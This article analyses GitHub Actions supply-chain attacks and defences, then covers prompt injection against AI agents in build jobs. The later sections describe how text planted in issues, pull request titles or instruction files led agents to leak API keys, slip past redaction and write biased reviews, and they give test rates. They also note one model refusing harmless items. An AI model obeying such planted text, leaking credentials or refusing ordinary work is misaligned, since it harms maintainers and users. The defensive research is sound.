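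Wiz infers that the prt-scan attacker used AI because the attacker worked quickly and adapted code to each project's language. It cites about seven pull requests an hour over 22 hours, although its own total for the last account works out at about 18 an hour. An ordinary script could open pull requests at either rate. The adapted code is better evidence that the attacker used a model, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the targets or ran the campaign without supervision.

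## Which defences would have stopped the recorded attacks

The wfx-loot attacker used valid accounts, so a project could have fixed every unsafe pull request workflow and still lost its secrets. Researchers have rarely tested a defence by repeating an attack with and without it, so judging one mostly means finding the step in the recorded attack that it would have blocked. In a few cases the victim already had the defence, and the incident shows how it performed.

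### Separating outsiders' code from credentials

The most direct defence against a pwn request is GitHub Security Lab's two-workflow arrangement, in which the workflow with credentials treats the other's results as data.

Suppose a project wants to mark each pull request with the percentage of code that its tests cover. The first workflow runs the tests:

```yaml
name: Test proposed change
on: pull_request
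permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: make coverage
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: result
          path: coverage.txt
```

In this job, `make coverage` writes a whole number to `coverage.txt`. An outsider can change any of this, including the workflow file, but the job holds nothing worth stealing.

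The second workflow comes from the default branch, where the outsider cannot edit it:

```yaml
name: Report coverage
on:
  workflow_run:
    workflows: [Test proposed change]
    types: [completed]
permissions:
  actions: read
  statuses: write
jobs:
  report:
    if: >
      github.event.workflow_run.event == 'pull_request' &&
      github.event.workflow_run.conclusion == 'success'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
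    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: result
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/result
          run-id: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.id }}
          github-token: ${{ github.token }}
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          COMMIT: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.head_sha }}
        run: |
          value=$(head -c 4 "$RUNNER_TEMP/result/coverage.txt")
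          [[ "$value" =~ ^[0-9]{1,3}$ ]] || exit 1
          gh api "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/statuses/$COMMIT" \
            -f state=success -f context=coverage \
            -f description="Coverage: $value%"
```

The job unpacks the artifact in a temporary folder. GitHub recommends this in *How to scan GitHub Actions workflows for security issues*, because a hostile archive could otherwise overwrite files that a later step runs. The script then reads at most four bytes and stops unless they form a number of one to three digits. An outsider can't get a command into the job this way, but can still write a false 100 to the file, so the project shouldn't merge a change based on that number. The job takes the commit to mark from GitHub's record of the first run, so a forged artifact can't attach the result to someone else's pull request.

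The caches have to be separate too. They already are for ordinary pull requests from forks, but TanStack ran both of its separate jobs under `pull_request_target`, which at the time shared the release workflow's cache. Since GitHub's restriction in June 2026, a project that relied on such a workflow to fill the cache needs a different one, such as a workflow triggered by a push. It can instead declare a write-capable `cache-mode`, but GitHub warns that this brings back the poisoning risk. The safest release job restores no shared cache, which makes releases slower.

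#### Where the split goes wrong

Running a workflow only on releases doesn't protect a `workflow_run` job that follows it, although some maintainers told GitHub's researchers that it did. An outsider can't create a release, but can open a pull request that changes the first workflow's trigger to `pull_request`. The first workflow then runs, and the privileged workflow starts after it.

GitHub advises checking which event started the first workflow, but the check printed in its article, `github.event_name != 'pull_request'`, doesn't work. In a `workflow_run` job, `github.event_name` is always `workflow_run`, so the condition is always true. The example above uses the correct field, as does GitHub Security Lab's sample. GitHub also found projects, including Amazon's Karpenter provider and Cloudflare's Workers SDK, that relied on checking who owned the repository. That check also always passes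 because the job runs in the base repository.

With the split, maintainers have to keep a second workflow file and wait longer for results. GitHub Security Lab notes that some actions fail in the second workflow because they expect pull request details that GitHub doesn't supply there. Tests that need a password, for instance to download private libraries, can't run in the first workflow, so a maintainer has to review the change and then run them.

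### Read-only tokens

A workflow can limit its `GITHUB_TOKEN` with a `permissions` block, and GitHub withholds any permission the block omits, including the one needed to request an OIDC token. At Nx, `contents: read` would have stopped the attacker from creating the branch that led to the npm token. At PyTorch, the same setting would have kept the researchers from editing a release or reaching the secrets on the hosted runner, although another job on the compromised machine might have held something else of value.

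Limiting each job's permissions is one of the easier defences to set up, although maintainers have to work out what each job needs, and some jobs will fail until they get it right. It does little to protect a release job, which often needs write access.

A read-only token leaves stored secrets exposed, as Sysdig's researchers showed at Splunk. Khan's second attack on Angular also got around a read-only token, through the cache.

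Datadog Security Labs reports that Datadog's existing controls stopped hackerbot-claw's attack on one of its repositories. Sharma found signs that the attacker's code ran there. Both accounts could be right if the code ran but obtained nothing useful. Datadog doesn't name the controls, so the case is weak evidence for any one of them.

### Approval

A person can approve an outsider's code before it runs, or approve a job before it receives secrets.

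If PyTorch had required approval for every outsider, a maintainer could have noticed that the researchers' pull request changed a workflow. However, GitHub's approval rule doesn't cover `pull_request_target`. Cloud Posse had long required approval for workflows from pull requests, and its *Security Update* describes how easy it was to assume that this policy covered the trigger. Aviv Donenfeld, a security researcher, found a preview workflow that it did not cover. Cloud Posse removed the workflow and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

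Projects that build their own approval step, using a label or a comment, must ensure the job runs the commit the maintainer reviewed. According to GitHub, `head.ref` names the outsider's branch, which can change after approval, while `head.sha` names one fixed commit. A comment event doesn't include that commit, so the workflow has to look it up later, and the outsider can push new code in between. Checking the commenter's permissions doesn't help when a maintainer wrote the comment. Checking that the last commit is older than the comment doesn't help either, because an attacker can forge a commit's date. GitHub prefers labels on an ordinary `pull_request` trigger, whose event data includes the commit.

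Requiring a reviewer to approve each job that uses an environment would have protected that environment's secrets from wfx-loot, unless the attacker also controlled a reviewer's account. It would have done little against the altered Codecov script or `tj-actions/changed-files`, because the reviewer would have seen a routine run of an unchanged workflow.

An environment can also limit its secrets to protected branches without requiring a reviewer. Chainguard's *Working as unexpected* describes getting such a secret by creating a new branch whose name matched a wildcard protection rule. The rule covered branches that didn't exist yet, so the new branch's workflow received the secret. Zorz reports that the wfx-loot script forged passing results to get past branch protection that depended only on automated checks.

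npm added a later approval in May 2026. Under staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. TanStack's maintainers would probably have refused 84 versions that they hadn't expected. They might not have noticed malicious code in a single planned release.

All of these approvals take someone's time, and a maintainer who approves dozens of routine runs may stop reading what they approve. After its attack, TanStack considered the stricter rule of accepting pull requests by invitation only, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. That would have blocked the attacker's pull request, but it would also turn away outside contributors whose fixes open-source projects depend on.

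### Ephemeral runners

An ephemeral runner with a clean disk would have stopped the PyTorch attack, because the researchers' background program would have disappeared before a job with a more privileged token arrived.

The current job's credentials are still exposed on a new machine. This happened on the new hosted machines that ran TanStack's release job and many victims' copies of `tj-actions/changed-files`.

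For self-hosted runners that handle `pull_request_target` jobs, GitHub recommends restricting access to internal systems and using each machine only once. Both are necessary because even a single job may last long enough to explore a company's network. Single-use machines are a considerable burden for large projects, since each one takes time to start and has to install its tools again. PyTorch once went back to persistent machines because it was short of capacity.

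CircleCI suggests that customers consider using their own runners for privileged work, so that they control the network and the cloud permissions. Customers then also have to clean the machines. Moving jobs to their own runners would not have protected secrets that customers still stored in CircleCI's database.

### OIDC in place of stored keys

GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from build jobs "the number one thing you can do" against these attacks. This would have helped CircleCI's customers, since the stolen databases could not have contained cloud keys they had never stored there. But OIDC could not have replaced every stolen credential, because the intruder also took the tokens that gave CircleCI access to customers' code.

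PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who altered workflows to steal publishing tokens for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. They obtained some tokens but apparently didn't use them, and PyPI cancelled the affected ones. A project that publishes through OIDC has no such token for attackers to steal.

An attacker who can write to the repository may be able to request a new credential. On June 1, 2026, according to BoostSecurity, someone with a compromised maintainer's account pushed a fake release workflow to short-lived branches of a Red Hat project. The workflow obtained OIDC tokens and published more than 30 malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Protection on the project's `main` branch didn't stop the attack because the attacker used other branches. A trust rule that accepted only jobs from `main` would have blocked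 this route.

Stricter rules about which jobs can access the cloud don't protect a job that is still allowed to log in. Robert points out that even in a carefully restricted deployment workflow, a cloud token valid for 15 minutes gives a prepared attacker enough time. The `tj-actions/changed-files` attack likewise exposed any job that had already logged in to Amazon's cloud when the altered action ran, according to trackr.live's *OIDC trust policies are the CI/CD attack surface nobody is watching*.

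With OIDC, teams no longer have to rotate keys, but they must write and check a trust rule for each service, and not every service accepts OIDC. Attackers can also use these rules to hide their access, as wfx-loot did by adding its own in Microsoft's cloud.

### Pinning

Pinning to a clean commit protected some users of `tj-actions/changed-files` and would have protected the others. Datadog Security Labs found that 71% of organisations never pin any action to a hash. Datadog sells a scanner that flags unpinned actions, but its figure is consistent with a 2021 finding by Koishybayev and colleagues that 1% of references were pinned to a hash.

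A pinned action can still load unpinned code. Codecov's GitHub action downloaded the Bash Uploader each time it ran, so pinning the action would not have pinned the script. A job would have needed to compare the script's hash with a trusted value before running it. An action can also call other actions by tag, which is how attackers stole the `changed-files` repository's token.

Maintainers also have to update the hashes. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, can propose the changes. Since July 2026 it has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates. That delay would have outlasted the roughly 21 hours in which the tj-actions tags were malicious, but not the two months in which Codecov's altered script went unnoticed.

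In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) proposed adding a `dependencies:` section to workflow files that would record the hash of every action, including those that other actions call. A mismatch would stop the run before any job started, and reviewers would see each update as a change in a pull request. GitHub aimed for general release in about September, but its summary of changes shipped through July doesn't include locking. A project that generated its lock during an attack could record the malicious version, so someone would still have to check what it locked.

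### Limits on outgoing connections

Code that steals a secret must then send it off the runner. Codecov's altered script sent secrets to a server that no customer's build needed to contact. If a customer had allowed its runners to connect only to a short list of known addresses, the script would have failed to send the secrets.

The `tj-actions/changed-files` attack is a less certain case. Blocking the download that triggered StepSecurity's alert would have stopped the theft, but the evidence comes from StepSecurity, which sells the monitoring. If the attacker had put the code in the action itself, network limits would have done very little, because the secrets leaked through the build log.

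Blocking known bad addresses is a weaker defence than allowing only approved ones. wfx-loot first sent stolen data to servers whose addresses researchers published. By about 05:30 UTC on November 12, two days into the campaign, StepSecurity had found new copies that sent the data only to a Telegram chat, so blocking the published addresses no longer worked.

Even a short list of permitted addresses has to include the services the job uses. At PyTorch, the researchers controlled the runner through GitHub. At TanStack, the malware uploaded packages to npm from a job meant to publish there. Once wfx-loot had opened an Amazon role to any account, the attacker could use the role from outside without receiving a key. Blocking such a change requires tighter permissions in the cloud account.

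GitHub's roadmap describes a firewall for hosted runners that sits outside the virtual machine, so code with administrator rights inside can't switch it off. It would filter by domain and type of web request. The version in technical preview by about July 2026 only recorded traffic. Maintainers who turn on blocking once it's available will have to list everything their builds download, and update the list whenever a dependency moves.

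### Eight defences against six attacks

Each row of the table covers one defence, assessed on its own against the attacks as they happened. "Prevents" means the defence would have blocked the recorded route to the damage, and "limits" means the attacker would have gained less or kept it for a shorter time. The judgements are inferences from the incident records, except where a cell says "observed", which means at least one victim had the defence or condition in place.

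| Defence | PyTorch | Codecov | CircleCI | tj-actions | TanStack | wfx-loot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs and caches | Does not affect | Limits (observed) | Does not affect | Limits | Prevents | Does not affect |
| Read-only `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Limits | Does not affect | Does not affect | Limits | Does not affect (observed) | Does not affect |
| Approval of outsiders' runs | Prevents, if the reviewer notices | Does not affect | Does not affect | Does not affect | Does not affect (observed) | Does not affect |
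| Approval before a job gets secrets | Limits | Does not affect | Does not affect | Does not affect | Does not affect | Limits |
| Ephemeral runners | Prevents | Does not affect | Does not affect | Does not affect (observed) | Does not affect (observed) | Does not affect |
| OIDC in place of stored keys | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not affect (observed) | Limits |
| Pinning by hash | Does not affect | Prevents, if it covers the script | Does not affect | Prevents (observed) | Does not affect | Does not affect |
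| Short list of permitted connections | Does not affect | Prevents | Does not affect | Prevents, if it blocks the download | Does not affect | Limits |

Separate jobs are rated "does not affect" for PyTorch because the outsider's job was already separate from the privileged jobs and shared only the machine with them. For Codecov, the observed case is the customer who had attached no secrets to the job that ran the uploader.

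### Binding secrets to a workflow

None of these defences would have prevented wfx-loot, because an attacker with a stolen account can add or change a workflow to request ordinary repository secrets. In its roadmap, GitHub proposed scoped secrets, which a project could tie to a particular branch, environment or workflow file. It also proposed that write access to a repository no longer include the right to manage its secrets. GitHub planned to release both changes by about September 2026, but neither is in its list of changes shipped up to July.

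Scoped secrets should stop an attacker who adds a new workflow on a temporary branch, but they may not stop one who changes code that an approved workflow already runs. StepSecurity found that the wfx-loot attacker had also pasted the credential-stealing code into ordinary shell scripts such as `update.sh`, without changing the workflow file. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the TanStack attacker did not modify the publishing workflow either.

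StepSecurity argues that branch protection and code review keep missing malicious workflow files, and it sells a policy that withholds secrets from workflows nobody has reviewed. That policy would also miss `update.sh` if it examined only workflow files. To close this gap, a project has to require a second person to review every change to a branch whose jobs receive secrets, which is hard for the many projects with only one maintainer.

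## AI agents running inside build jobs

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get code or a shell command onto a runner, but when a workflow runs an AI agent, ordinary prose can be enough. An agent is a program that passes a task to a language model, carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command or posting a comment, and returns the results so the model can choose the next action. Maintainers use agents in build jobs to label new issues, answer questions and review pull requests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

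### How text becomes a command

An agent has to read an issue to label it, so the workflow puts the issue's title and description into the prompt (the text it sends to the model), next to the maintainer's instructions. The model receives everything as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the maintainer's instructions from the issue's text. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider writes text that the model processes as instructions. If the model then outputs a command, the agent runs it in a job that may hold credentials.

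*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 actions that use AI, distinguishes two routes of attack. On the "prompt-to-agent" route, the outsider's text steers the agent into misusing its own tools. On the "prompt-to-script" route, the text influences the agent's answer, which a later step puts into a script. This second route is expression injection in which the text acts through a model. Maintainers who would never paste an issue's title into a shell command might see no harm in pasting a label that the model suggested.

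Maintainers can prevent ordinary expression injection by passing the outsider's text in an environment variable, so that the shell treats it as data. This doesn't stop prompt injection, because the text is still part of the model's input.

### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described this weakness in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub AI Inference, a service for calling a model from a workflow. Daelman works for Aikido, which later investigated wfx-loot.

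The main example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The agent could run only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but it could publish text by editing an issue. The job also had a Gemini API key (which lets its holder use Google's models at the owner's expense), a Google Cloud access token and a `GITHUB_TOKEN`. In Aikido's test, instructions in an issue led the agent to write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue's description.

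Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it did not expose any of Google's real credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report, which suggests the original had the same weakness.

Daelman also writes that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but doesn't name them. According to the same article, only some workflows had confirmed exploit paths, and some attacks required a collaborator's permissions. A company that lets only collaborators start its agent is much less exposed than Google was, and readers can't tell how many of the five had that restriction. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for the flaw.

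By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions don't run for people without write access. A maintainer has to turn this check off before a stranger can start the agent, for example to let it answer newcomers' questions. Codex has a second protection that the maintainer would also have to disable. Daelman found that with Claude's check off, it was almost always possible to leak a privileged token, even if the workflow kept the outsider's text out of the prompt, because Claude could fetch the text with its own tools.

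### Comment and Control

*Comment and Control* (Guan, April 2026) describes attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped with the tests on Google's and GitHub's agents. The attacker sends instructions and collects credentials through GitHub itself, so they don't need an outside server.

| Product | Where the instructions were | What leaked | Where it appeared | Bounty |
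|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | An Anthropic API key and a `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including a `GITHUB_TOKEN` and a personal access token | A file in a pull request | $500 |

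Anthropic's security reviewer ran with no limits on its tools and inherited all the job's environment variables. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 on a ten-point severity scale and blocked the command Guan had used to list running processes, but Guan points out that another command gives the same information. Anthropic also told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the product's documentation says to use the reviewer only on trusted pull requests and recommends approval for all external contributors. This advice is honest, but it restricts the reviewer's use on strangers' pull requests, which most need a security review.

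GitHub had tried harder to prevent theft. Copilot removed credentials from the environment of the commands its agent ran, but those commands could still read them from the environments of Copilot's main process and a helper process. GitHub also scanned commits for text that looked like a credential, but the agent got past this by encoding the text. A firewall limited the agent's connections but had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivered its work. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot before the agent would start, but Guan had hidden the instructions in a kind of comment that GitHub's normal page view doesn't display.

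GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened it after Guan used the product's own code to show that GitHub had designed the product to prevent such a leak. GitHub then called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

Lyons reports that none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. Guan knew of users pinned to a vulnerable version who, without an advisory, might not learn they needed to update.

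The attack through a pull request title also depends on the trigger. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, a fork's job receives no secrets. The AI provider's key is normally one of those secrets, so the agent can't call its model. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' code therefore has a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, which does provide them. Workflows that start when someone opens or comments on an issue also get the repository's secrets.

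#### One tool outside the sandbox

The runner's virtual machine confined the code in these tests, but some products had a second boundary inside it, between the agent's tools and the credentials. Microsoft's threat intelligence team found a gap in Claude Code Action's version of that boundary. When outsiders could start the agent, the action ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox and removed credentials from their environment, but it ran the file-reading tool in the main process. Linux presents a process's environment as a file, so the agent could use that tool to read the Anthropic API key.

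Microsoft's researchers expected the model to refuse to print a recognisable key, so they disguised the request and had the model alter the key before printing it. The alteration also got the key past GitHub's redaction. The researchers reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and on May 5 Anthropic blocked the tool from reading sensitive files of this kind. Unlike most leaks from build jobs, this one involved a failure of isolation, although the attack would have been pointless if the key had been on another machine.

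In August, *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) covered research by the security company Novee into critical flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An attacker could exploit these flaws through a single GitHub issue.

### The reviewer that refused

hackerbot-claw, whose other targets included Trivy, tried to turn an AI reviewer against its own project on February 28, 2026. The project, `ambient-code/platform`, kept guidance for Claude in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code loads as trusted instructions. The attacker opened a pull request that replaced the file. According to Sharma, the new text asked Claude to deface the project's README, push the change and post a false approval.

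The workflow used `pull_request_target`, fetched the fork's version of the file and let any GitHub user start the agent with a token that could change code. Sharma notes that Anthropic's examples do none of these things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the attacker's instructions and posted a warning about them. The attacker then opened another pull request that disguised the instructions as review guidelines, and Claude refused again.

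The workflow also limited Claude to four commands, which let it view pull requests, list issues and post comments. It could not have edited the README or pushed a change even if it had obeyed. But posting reviews was its job, so only its refusal prevented the false approval.

Two refusals are weak evidence of how often Claude refuses. An attack that works half the time fails twice in a row one time in four. The same attacker made both attempts, against the same model in the same workflow, and asked for unwanted changes to the repository but never for a credential. Refusals are also easier to notice than successful attacks. Claude announced its refusal on the pull request, while an agent that printed a key in a log might go unnoticed.

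### Tests on other models

Isbarov and colleagues tested this kind of attack in temporary repositories they created. They ran real workflows built on the vendors' agents and tried each attack five times. Some attacks were in the text of a pull request or an issue, and others were in an instruction file that the pull request added, such as `CLAUDE.md`. The table counts the attacks that worked. On GitHub, each attack had the same result in all five runs against a given model.

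| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

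Instruction files worked better because the agent's software presents them to the model as guidance from the project's owner. Nothing in the model's input shows that a stranger supplied the file. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed the instructions in both files. The zeros are weak evidence that a model resists the attack, since five failures in five runs are consistent with an attack that works up to 43% of the time.

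One of the file attacks worked without the agent having to run any command. The pull request added security code with a subtle flaw, and the instruction file said that another team reviewed such code. Claude followed the file and reported only unrelated problems, although it found the flaw when the file was absent. Limiting the agents' tools stopped the credential thefts that Isbarov and colleagues tested, but all four attempts to bias a review still worked.

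They also repeated 69 combinations of attack, model and task in three simulators. Fourteen of the 69 had worked on GitHub. Ten of those failed in one simulator and all 14 failed in the other two, partly because the simulated machines had no token on disk for a hijacked agent to find. A good score in a simulator is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe in a build job.

#### Real attacks on late-2026 models

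In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers. They found 43 attacks on agents, or one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal the agent's secrets. One, in the Gemini CLI repository, named the project's agent and the shell tool it used, so the attacker had evidently studied the workflow.

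The researchers replayed all 43 against five models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, obeyed eight (19%), one of them only in part. Four of the eight were attempts to steal secrets. GPT-5.6 Terra and the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus obeyed none. Luna's result may matter most, since a project would be likely to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

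Zero out of 43 is much better evidence than two refusals, but the test was easier than a real attack. Each model gave only one response and had fake tools that did nothing, so the researchers could judge longer attacks only by their first step. They did not test a Google model, although four of the attacks were in the Gemini CLI repository. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal and try again. hackerbot-claw made six attempts at awesome-go before it got a token.

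Caution also made some models less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and still returned none for six after the researchers had removed the hidden text. An attacker could exploit this to stop a project's agent from handling certain issues.

Other researchers have had more success against recent models. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof-of-concept attack on Claude Code and Codex while they searched code for vulnerabilities. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused hackerbot-claw, so whether a model refuses evidently depends a great deal on how the attacker asks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that such an attack works on a default installation of either tool when a user asks it to review code containing hidden instructions.

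### A build job with and without an agent

| | Ordinary build job | Build job with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the instructions | The workflow's author chooses the commands, though an outsider may control the tests and scripts they run | The author sets the task and the model chooses the commands; anyone whose text the agent reads may influence the choice |
| Credentials in reach | The job's token and the secrets it receives | The same, and usually a key for the AI provider |
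| What persists | On a new machine, no local files; caches and artifacts remain | The same, and hostile text stays on GitHub for a later agent to read |
| What is logged | The output of steps the author listed | The agent's actions and reasoning, if the settings keep them |

Hostile text remains after the runner is destroyed at the end of a job. Nakibly and Babo found that 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place on November 10, 2026, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. At PyTorch, the researchers had to leave a program running on a machine to catch a later job, whereas a hidden instruction can stay in an issue until an agent reads it. If maintainers merge a hostile instruction file, it can affect every later session.

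Full logs make an agent's actions easier to investigate, but Microsoft points out that an attacker can also print a stolen key in them. At `ambient-code/platform`, the build log left out Claude's reasoning, but GitHub's job summary preserved it along with every tool call, which is why so much is known about the refusals.

### When the agent itself is untrusted

Besides guarding against outsiders who mislead the agent, a project might distrust the agent itself, for instance because its model could have a harmful tendency that nobody has found. The precautions used for code in a stranger's pull request also help here: a new machine for each job, a read-only token, and a separate job that holds the secrets and checks the agent's results before using them.

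Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for AI workflows, which allows a workflow at most two of these: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. It is reasonable to count an untrusted agent as untrusted input, even when no stranger has written to it. Its workflow could then have only one of the other two.

A model's refusal to follow strangers' instructions is no longer very reassuring, because the model may still do something harmful that nobody asked for. Its written reasoning is only its own account of what it did. A log of its commands is better evidence, as long as the agent can't delete it. Khan's stolen `GITHUB_TOKEN` had permission to delete run logs, so a project should withhold that permission from any agent it distrusts.

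An agent is less like a stranger's code when it has several ways to do the same thing. A maintainer can usually list the commands and servers an ordinary build needs, because it runs much the same steps each time. An agent chooses its own steps, so if one command is blocked, it may use another. Guan recommends allowing only the tools a task requires, which is safer than banning dangerous ones. But the agent in Google's repository had only four permitted commands, and they were enough to publish its keys. Maintainers therefore have to consider what an agent could do by combining its permitted tools with everything it can read.

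An agent also needs some credentials, to reach its model and, if it reviews code, to post its reviews. A project that only tests a stranger's code can do so on a machine with nothing worth stealing. The project could keep the model's key in a separate service that forwards the agent's requests, so the agent could use the key but not copy it. That would prevent theft of the key, but not misuse of powers the agent is supposed to have. Microsoft describes an outsider who got an agent to prepare a pull request that added malicious code to a documentation site. The agent used its tools as their designer intended, and no credential leaked.

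Separating jobs is also harder, because the privileged job has to validate the agent's output. In the earlier coverage example, the second job could check that its input was a number of at most three digits, but no such check can establish whether a code review is honest. Nakibly and Babo advise never letting a model's verdict alone satisfy a security gate, so a person still has to read an outsider's change before a project merges it.
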